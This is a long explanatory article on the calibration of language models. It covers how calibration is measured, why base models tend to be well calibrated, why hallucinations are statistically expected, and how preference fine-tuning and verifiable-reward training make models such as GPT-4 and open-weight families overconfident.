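# How preference fine-tuning makes language models overconfident, and how calibration can be restored

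## What calibration means and how it is measured in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, or token. These probabilities can be read as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if, for example, answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. Models are usually calibrated, or close to it, after pretraining, the long first phase in which they only learn to predict text. Developers then train them further, on people's preferences between answers or on rewards for correct ones. This makes a model better at following instructions and solving problems, but its probabilities often become a worse guide to when it is right. OpenAI first reported this effect for GPT-4, and *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found it across different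 models and preference-training methods.

### Confidence against accuracy

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. A weather forecaster passes the same test if rain falls on 40% of the days with a 40% forecast. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

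where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. The condition concerns groups of answers, never a single one, and it holds or fails for a particular set of questions, so the same model may pass on trivia and fail on school mathematics. It also looks only at the answer the model chose. Classwise calibration is a stricter demand, which applies the same test to the probability of every option, including those the model passed over.

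A finite test has too few answers at any exact confidence to check the equation directly. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence in a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident model's average confidence is higher than its average accuracy, so its points lie mostly below the diagonal. The diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, so a point far below the diagonal may represent only a few answers.

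Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by their size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the number of answers in all. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap is 0.20 in the 90% bin and zero in the 60% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

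Here the ECE equals the model's overconfidence, which is the gap between its average confidence of 75% and its accuracy of 65%. The two can differ because ECE counts gaps in both directions. If the model had got 80 answers right in the 60% bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, so the model would not be overconfident overall, but the ECE would be 0.20. To see the direction of the gaps, a reader needs the diagram or the two averages.

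### Why a low ECE is not enough

A model that attaches 65% confidence to every one of those 200 answers has an ECE of zero, because its accuracy is also 65%, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Xiao and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model that assigns 25% to each of four options, whatever the question, is perfectly calibrated and right a quarter of the time.

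Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence in its arithmetic answers, and compared it with a baseline that gave the same confidence for every answer. On one of their two test sets, the baseline had the smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy, 8.5 percentage points against 19.0 for the trained model. The baseline did well there because the model's accuracy on the test questions happened to be close to its accuracy on the training questions.

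The way researchers estimate ECE can also mislead. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, consider questions whose true chances of a "yes" are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One forecaster reports each true chance, and another reports 1/2 every time. The constant forecaster gets the lower measured ECE because all its predictions fall in one bin, where the luck of individual outcomes averages out. With 10,000 questions and ten bins, chance alone gives the truthful forecaster an ECE of about 0.010 and the constant forecaster about 0.003. Lu and colleagues also tested versions of an image classifier and found that the relation between calibration error and predictive quality reversed when they went from 5 bins to 2,000. Language-model studies commonly use ten bins, so the distortion is smaller, but a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in ECE between models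 deserves little weight. On a test of reasonable size, a drop from 0.20 to 0.05 is too large to be binning noise.

The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves.

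In the 200-answer example, 70 of the right answers have 90% confidence and 60 have 60%, while 30 of the wrong answers have 90% and 40 have 60%. A random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one with probability (70/130) × (40/70) ≈ 0.31, and the two tie with probability of about 0.49. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.55, so this model's confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

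AUROC does not measure calibration. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) points out that any transformation that keeps the confidences in the same order leaves the ROC curve unchanged. A model that gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but is very badly calibrated. If post-training raises ECE while AUROC holds steady, the confidences still separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before, so a later correction can still help. One such correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number. If AUROC falls, the confidences separate right from wrong answers less well, and no correction that preserves their order can reverse this.

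The Brier score depends on both. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The table gives all three measures for the example, for the same answers with the stated probability of 90% changed to 70%, and for the constant forecaster.

| Confidence on the 200 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.245 |
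| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.225 |
| 65% throughout | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2275 |

A lower Brier score is better, so the overconfident model does worse than the constant one, even though its confidence carries slightly more information about which answers are correct. Dimitriadis and colleagues split an average score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast at the overall accuracy. For the overconfident model, that is 0.020 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245, so miscalibration raises its score by eight times as much as discrimination lowers it.

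### Scores that reward the true probability

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best score on average, and strictly proper if every other stated probability does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating probabilities they did not believe.

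Take an answer whose true chance of being right is 0.7, and a model that states $q$. The expected Brier loss is

$$0.7\,(1-q)^2 + 0.3\,q^2 = 0.21 + (q - 0.7)^2 .$$

If a model's answers are correct 70% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, the lowest possible. Stating 1.0 gives 0.30, and stating 0.5 gives 0.25. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty itself, and the rest is the squared difference between the stated confidence and 0.7.

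The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, and it is also strictly proper. It penalizes false certainty far more heavily. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.61 for stating 0.7, 1.39 for stating 0.99, and infinite for stating 1.0, because the answer will sometimes be wrong. Minimizing the logarithmic score is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model to data and the way language models are pretrained.

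A score that only counts correct answers does not guarantee calibrated probabilities. Its effect depends on how the model uses its probabilities to choose an answer. If the model always gives its likeliest option, the score depends only on which option that is. With two options, a model earns the same score whether it gives its favourite a probability of 0.51, 0.7 or 1.0. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) classes this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that the true probability earns the best expected score but other probabilities can earn the same.

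During reinforcement learning, though, the model samples its answer, so it gives each option as often as its own probabilities dictate, and then the score actively favours overconfidence. Let option A be right with chance 0.7 and option B with chance 0.3, and let the model choose A with probability $q$. Its expected score is

$$0.7\,q + 0.3\,(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4\,q ,$$

which rises all the way to $q = 1$. A model that matches the true chances scores 0.58, and one that puts everything on A scores 0.70. The general proof is one line. If option $k$ is right with chance $p_k$ and the model gives it probability $q_k$, then

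$$\sum_k p_k q_k \;\le\; \max_k p_k \sum_k q_k \;=\; \max_k p_k ,$$

with equality only when all the model's probability sits on the likeliest option, or on options tied for likeliest. Stating the true chances therefore loses to certainty, except where the true chances are themselves certain or evenly tied. The rule is not even proper. Gneiting and Raftery make the corresponding point about the linear score, which pays out the probability placed on the event that occurred and so encourages forecasters to exaggerate the most likely outcome.

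Two recent papers on models that choose from a list of options apply this to training. *SanSi* (2026) notes that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one trains the model's choice of answer but not the probability it assigns. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) concludes that a model trained this way should be overconfident. Both also describe a small fix, subtracting from the reward the probability the model gave to the option it picked. With this fix, the average training step in the example raises $q$ when it is below 0.7 and lowers it when it is above, and the average gradient is that of a halved Brier score.

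When every training question has a definite answer, a "true chance of 0.7" that the answer is A describes a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, 70% of which have A as the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that the outcome is fixed once the model has answered, but a model with limited information and computation can still be uncertain about it. A model that learns to tell these questions apart, or memorizes them, no longer faces the trade-off on them. The proof shows which behavior the reward favors, but how far a given training run moves toward that behavior has to be measured.

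### How a model is made

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text. It learns to predict each next token and is graded by the logarithmic score on every prediction. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. The base checkpoint of Instella-MoE, an open model with 16 billion parameters, began with 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining (Liu, Ranjan et al., 2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives a base model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with stray facts about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar. Everything done to a model after pretraining is called post-training.

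Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with the same next-token loss on a much smaller set of example answers, often written by people for this purpose. The model learns the question-and-answer format. Because the loss is still the logarithmic score, the model is still trained to match a distribution over next tokens, but now it is the distribution in the examples.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the SFT model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced, that gives each answer a single score. This training fits the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts which answer people prefer. Under the usual formula, an answer that scores one point higher than its rival has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers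 then train the language model to generate answers that score highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, set out these three steps in the form that most later work copied.

A reward model is only an approximation of human taste, and a language model that optimizes hard against it will find its mistakes. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting point. In the version that *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes, the model in effect maximizes

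$$\text{reward} - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model it began as, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart their probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Nothing in the reward asks whether the model's probabilities match its accuracy. The penalty protects calibration only indirectly, by keeping the model near a starting point that may have had some.

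Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward model. It uses the same kind of data, a preferred and a rejected answer to one prompt, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or coding task, and a program compares the result with the known answer or runs tests on it, giving a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. This is the correctness-only score from the proof above, and it is the main way developers train reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Damani and colleagues point out that a lucky guess receives the same reward as a confident right answer, and a wrong answer scores no lower than an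 admission of ignorance, so the model always has an incentive to guess.

Developers combine and order these stages differently. Instella-MoE went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning for instruction following, and finally learning from several teacher models. Liu and colleagues released the weights from each major stage, so anyone could measure calibration before and after each one.

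### Reading a confidence from a model

All of the measures above need a number for each answer, and researchers obtain it in four main ways.

Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. It is simplest to compute for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Xiao and colleagues divide the probability of each letter by the total for A, B, C and D. If the model puts 0.54 on A, 0.18 on B, 0.09 each on C and D, and 0.10 on other tokens, its confidence in A is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60.

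Sampled confidence is the share of a model's repeated answers to a question that have the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question many times, sampling directly from its probabilities. A strong second model then reduced each reply to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. If seven out of ten replies are Paris, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 0.7.

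Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its output, as a number ("61%") or in words ("medium"). Scoring words requires converting them to probabilities. Lin and colleagues used five words, from "lowest" to "highest", each covering a fifth of the probability scale, and took the midpoint of each interval as the probability.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. They recorded the probability the model gave to "True", which they call P(True).

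## Apple's tests of pretrained models: why confidence matches accuracy before post-training

Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, so there is reason to expect good calibration on single tokens, and therefore on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. It is much less obvious why a model should be calibrated on open questions. If someone asks for the capital of France, a model can write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and no step of pretraining adds up the probabilities of these replies and compares the total with how often the answer is right. In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple reported that base models are still well calibrated on open questions, and proposed an explanation.

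### The earlier evidence from multiple choice

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large public collection, and several harder tests. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also improved when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

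Calibration depended on the question format. It was better when the prompt listed lettered options and the model only had to produce a letter than in BIG Bench's default format, where the model has to write out the option's text. Kadavath and colleagues did not expect calibrated probabilities without a visible list of options, because one answer can take many forms, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and its probability is split between them.

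Smaller format changes also hurt calibration. When the team replaced the last option of each question in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and the probabilities for that option became much less reliable. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and twenty solved examples in the prompt did not help. The same model was well calibrated when it judged whether a single proposed answer was true or false, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers was harder. Without solved examples, its P(True) for them was near 50% and poorly calibrated, but a few examples largely fixed this.

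These models are old, but the basic finding has held up. *SupportCal* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, and found that the base models were generally better calibrated. After 2022, it was still unclear whether the same holds when the model has no list of answers to choose from.

### Fifty answers to every question

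Nakkiran and colleagues tested models on four sets of open-ended questions. TriviaQA contains trivia, SimpleQA contains factual questions that its makers chose to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level mathematics. The models included base and post-trained versions from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, and ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

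Every prompt began with five solved examples, which set the style of the reply: a single word or phrase, a complete sentence, or written-out reasoning followed by an answer. The team used the reasoning style only for mathematics. Some models, especially those in the Qwen family, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt called for one word, so the team discarded mathematics replies in the one-word style that ran too long.

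The team tested each model on up to 10,000 questions per set. For each question, it computed the model's sampled confidence from 50 replies and took the most common answer as the model's own. It measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE, which replaces the fixed bins with a sliding window. In total, it ran more than 650 evaluations across the models, question sets and styles.

Nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram, where confidence equals accuracy. On competition mathematics, for example, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 in both styles. The sentence style is the harder test because the example sentences deliberately varied in structure, so that the model would phrase the same answer in many ways and no single token's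 probability would give its confidence in that answer.

Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, and the team found no relation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple choice. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge the difference but do not explain it. Small models may be bad at answering with a letter, in which case part of the improvement with size in the 2022 results came from the format. Neither team tested this.

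### Why pretraining should remove the error

The explanation starts with how a miscalibrated model could improve. Suppose that, on a group of questions, a model puts 70% of its probability on its most likely answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every reply that gives this answer by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, lowers the model's confidence to 60%. The relative probabilities of different wordings of the answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", stay the same.

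This change lowers the loss, the average logarithmic penalty that training tries to minimize. The part of the loss that depends on the choice of answer was

$$-(0.6\ln 0.7 + 0.4\ln 0.3) \approx 0.696,$$

and it becomes $-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) \approx 0.673$. The model would have predicted the right answers better with one crude adjustment, so a well-trained model should already have made it.

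To make this general, let $c$ be the model's confidence in its favourite answer to question $x$, and let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability it gives to the full reply $z$. A reweighting is a rule $\tau$ that assigns to each level of confidence a number between −1 and 1. It turns the model into

$$\tilde p_\tau(z \mid x) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} e^{\tau(c)}\, p(z \mid x) & \text{if } z \text{ expresses the favourite answer,} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

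In the example, $\tau(0.7) = \ln 0.64 \approx -0.44$. The theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues is that a model is calibrated in its sampled confidence exactly when no such rule lowers its loss:

$$\Pr(\text{favourite is right} \mid c) = c \;\text{ for every } c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln p(y \mid x)\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln \tilde p_\tau(y \mid x)\bigr] \;\text{ for every } \tau,$$

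where $y$ is the correct reply.

To prove this, we apply a rule at strength $\varepsilon$, so that the exponent is $\varepsilon\tau(c)$. The slope of the average loss at $\varepsilon = 0$ is then $\mathbb{E}[\tau(c)\,(c - r)]$, where $r$ is 1 if the favourite answer is right and 0 if not. If no rule lowers the loss, this slope must be zero for every $\tau$, since otherwise a small positive or negative $\varepsilon$ would lower the loss. The slope is zero for every $\tau$ only if $r$ averages $c$ at each level of confidence, which is calibration. Conversely, if the model is calibrated, the slope is zero for every $\tau$, and because the loss is convex in $\varepsilon$, it is at its minimum at $\varepsilon = 0$.

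Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, which matters more in practice because no real model is perfect. If the best reweighting would reduce the loss by $G$ per question, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is at most $\sqrt{G/2}$. In the example, $G$ is about 0.023, so the gap can be at most about 0.11, and it is 0.10. Closing a small gap reduces the loss very little, only about 0.001 per question for a model that is 70% confident and right 68% of the time. By this argument, base models should have small calibration errors, possibly of a few percentage points.

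The team does not prove that training finds the reweighting. It relies on an assumption from earlier theoretical work that a base model has already learned any improvement that is easy for it to learn. The assumption is modest, since it does not require the model to be the best possible predictor, and there is a partial proof for simpler settings. The team uses it to explain why image classifiers are sometimes severely overconfident while base language models are not. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the held-out loss has begun to rise.

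The assumption also requires the test questions to resemble the text the model learned from. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised to find miscalibration on TruthfulQA, because its questions target mistakes that people commonly write down. Kadavath and colleagues had found large models well calibrated on it, but with lettered answer options, so the two statements concern different tasks.

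The theorem applies only to training with the logarithmic loss or another proper scoring rule. It therefore covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR. Many of the post-trained models in the same experiments were overconfident.

### What the model has to predict before it writes

A language model cannot reweight whole replies directly, because it writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to adjust its very first token, when most of the reply does not yet exist. Nakkiran and colleagues work out what the adjustment must be. The new probability of each possible next token is proportional to

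$$\text{old probability} \times \bigl[\,1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\, g\,\bigr],$$

where $g$ is the chance that the finished reply will express the favourite answer if the model writes that token next.

Take the model that is 70% confident in Paris and should be 60% confident. Suppose it can begin its reply in three ways.

| First token | Old probability | Chance that the reply ends as Paris | New probability |
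|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.35 | 1 | 0.30 |
| "It's" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| "Rome" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 |

"Paris" becomes less likely and "Rome" more likely. "It's" keeps its probability of 0.50, because writing it doesn't change the chance of a Paris answer. If the model writes "It's", the correction comes at the next token, where the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.70 to 0.60. Overall confidence in Paris is then 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.60, as it should be.

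To carry this out, the model needs to estimate its confidence before it writes anything and how each token changes that confidence. It does not need to know the correct answer. Researchers can therefore check whether the condition holds for a given model and question set without an answer key, by testing whether the model can learn to predict the spread of its own answers.

The team ran this check on five base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GSM8K and all three reply styles. For each question, it sampled 50 replies and kept only the final answers. It then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, to produce those answers immediately after the question, in the same proportions. On 2,000 held-out questions, it measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adapted model's probabilities and the original model's actual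 distribution of answers. A small divergence means that the model can predict its own answers.

This gave 15 combinations of model and style. Those with a small divergence also had a small calibration error, while the five reasoning cases and the smallest model's sentence answers had a large divergence and a large error. The pattern fits the theory, but 15 points are few, and most of the contrast is between reasoning and direct answers. The smallest model's sentence answers are useful because they are the only case in which the add-on identified a failure unrelated to reasoning, which a theory that blamed only long reasoning would not have predicted.

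Kadavath and colleagues had trained a similar predictor in 2022. They asked a base model each trivia question 30 times, scored the replies, and trained the model to estimate, from the question alone, its chance of answering correctly. They call this estimate P(IK), for "I know". On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the missing last word of a passage, the same predictor's AUROC was only 0.606 and its estimates were uniformly too low. Training it on several kinds of task instead of trivia alone raised the LAMBADA AUROC to 0.853. A base model evidently has information about which questions it will answer correctly, but a predictor trained on one kind of question can be badly calibrated on another.

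### Why reasoning breaks the calibration

A model that reasons step by step through a hard mathematics problem usually cannot predict its final answer before it has done the working, since otherwise the working would add little. This violates the condition for calibration, so Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that reasoning would break calibration even in base models.

Three Qwen3 base models had calibration errors of 0.031 or less on competition mathematics when they answered directly, but errors of 0.20 to 0.23 when they reasoned first. The questions and the models were the same, so mathematics alone cannot explain the higher errors.

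Reasoning made the base models better at the task but also underconfident, because the experiment scores a model's most common answer and measures confidence as the share of solutions that reach it. Suppose a model solves a word problem 50 times, and 30 of its solutions reach the correct number while the other 20 contain slips that lead to scattered wrong ones. Its most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 0.60. This happens often on GSM8K, where accuracy is close to 100% even though the majority behind the most common answer is often slim. The confidence is a fair estimate of how often a single solution is right, but it is far too low for the most common answer among all 50.

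The same distinction limits the result's practical use. A person who asks a base model one question gets one reply, and must sample dozens more to learn how confident the model is. Nakkiran and colleagues set aside the extra computation this requires. They also leave open whether the confidence a model states in words would be calibrated for similar reasons. They tested the share of samples that give the most common answer. They do not expect the full distribution over all possible answers to be calibrated, because correcting it would take more reweightings than a model can learn.

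### Calibrated models must still make errors

Two months before the Apple paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave a simpler version of the loss argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and drew an awkward conclusion from it. Their paper is about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

Their argument uses the probabilities of whole statements, without grouping them by meaning. Let $p$ be the distribution of statements in the training text and $\hat p$ the model's distribution. Let $A$ be the set of statements to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply the model's probability for everything in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale. Apart from a constant, the loss is

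$$L(s) = -\,p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr),$$

and its slope at $s = 1$, where the model is unchanged, is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. The size of this slope is the miscalibration term that Kalai and colleagues call $\delta$. If the model puts 70% of its probability on statements in $A$, and 60% of the training text falls there, then $\delta = 0.10$, and the model could lower its loss by shrinking $s$. If training has reached a point where no such rescaling helps, $\delta$ is zero.

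This condition is much weaker than the one in the Apple paper because it checks only one threshold, while Nakkiran and colleagues check every level of confidence. A model that gives every plausible statement the same probability has $\delta = 0$, even though its probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones. The condition is still enough for a bound on errors.

The bound comes from using the model as a classifier. Let there be $|E|$ plausible false statements and $|V|$ valid ones, and label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Test this classifier on a mixture, half of it drawn from the training distribution, which is assumed to be free of errors, and half from random false statements. If it mislabels a share $m$ of the mixture, the model's own rate of false statements satisfies

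$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

In words, a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will produce false ones, unless it is miscalibrated.

For example, if a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model might spread its guesses evenly over 365 days. Each date then gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date false. It is right about the 364 wrong dates and wrong about the true one. True statements make up half of the test mixture, so $m = 1/2$. No date passes the threshold, so $\delta = 0$. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

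To estimate how often questions across a whole population will concern a birthday missing from the training text, Kalai and colleagues use the facts that the text contains exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), explains that the share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once estimates the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur once, about 20% of further birthday questions should concern people the text never covered. A calibrated base model should then get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

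The facts seen once are used only to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. This does not mean that models forget what they have read only once.

The exact theorem subtracts correction terms that shrink as the training data grow. With 20% of facts seen once and $\delta = 0$, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% if the training text contains a million such examples, and about 18% if it contains a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that this bound is nearly the best possible, by describing a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is only slightly above the share of facts seen once. Both results assume that the facts follow no pattern, so a model can't use other knowledge to guess them.

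In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason for a pretrained model to get facts wrong when they appear repeatedly in its training text, such as the titles of well-known books, or to make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules. When models make these errors, there must be another cause, such as a model too weak for the task or errors in the training text.

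A model can make this kind of error without being overconfident. A base model that has never seen a person's birthday will guess dates throughout the year, so 50 samples would show low confidence, even though each reply reads like a statement of fact. Kalai and colleagues saw this variation in DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained chat model. They asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong.

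Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model can avoid hallucination, though some writers have concluded otherwise from results like these. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what these cover and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it never states a falsehood. It outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text, which makes its $\delta$ large, so the bound still holds. Errors on unlearnable facts are unavoidable only for a model that keeps imitating its training text, as a base model does.

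In the bound, "calibrated" means that the model's statements match the training text. The database system is not calibrated in that sense, but its confidence still matches its accuracy, since it is right whenever it gives an answer. So post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, making it more honest about what it does not know without making its answers less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues think post-training often fails to do this because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

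## GPT-4 and open models measured before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), which show GPT-4's calibration on a subset of MMLU before and after post-training. For every question, OpenAI took the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D, grouped these probabilities into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were right. The base model's points lie almost exactly on the diagonal, with an ECE of about 0.007. After post-training, the ECE is about 0.074.

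The ECE of 0.074 understates how miscalibrated the model's chosen answers are, because OpenAI scored all four options, not just the chosen one. A model that always put all its probability on one letter and was right on 85% of questions would have 100% confidence and 85% accuracy on its chosen answers, a gap of 0.15. The other three letters would have 0% confidence, but 5% of them would be right, a gap of 0.05. Scoring every option gives an ECE of 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.075, half the figure for the chosen answers alone. An ECE near 0.074 could therefore come from a model this overconfident.

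The plots show that post-training can spoil nearly perfect calibration in a very capable model. OpenAI plotted only the first and last stages and did not release the weights, so we can't tell which part of post-training was responsible. The plots also cover only one benchmark. The released GPT-4 was much better calibrated on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that its answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, against 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. That comparison doesn't include a base model, but it suggests that GPT-4's calibration error is not fixed at 0.074.

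### Open models at the first and last stage

Some developers release both the base and post-trained weights, so anyone can repeat OpenAI's comparison. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did this on MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Post-training made all six models more accurate but worse calibrated. The average ECE rose from 0.062 for the base models to 0.220 for the post-trained versions in their usual chat format. It rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

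Accuracy accounts for some of this spread. A model that gives every answer 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, and Nakkiran and colleagues plot this as the upper limit on overconfidence. The small Gemma model answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its limit was about 0.42, and its ECE had reached that level. The large Llama model answered 79% correctly, so its limit was 0.21, and its ECE was about half that.

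Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they scored all four options, as OpenAI did, but the Brier score they report for the small Gemma model, 0.416, is too high for that. At 58% accuracy, a Brier score averaged over four options cannot exceed about 0.35. Their figures must refer to the chosen answer alone, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

Post-training harms calibration at least as much when the model has to write out its answer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects. They measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 gave (0.9 × 0.8 × 1.0)^(1/3) ≈ 0.90. The base models had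 ECEs between 0.017 and 0.097, and the post-trained models between 0.262 and 0.400. The number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 rose from between 38 and 104 per model to between 560 and 2,061.

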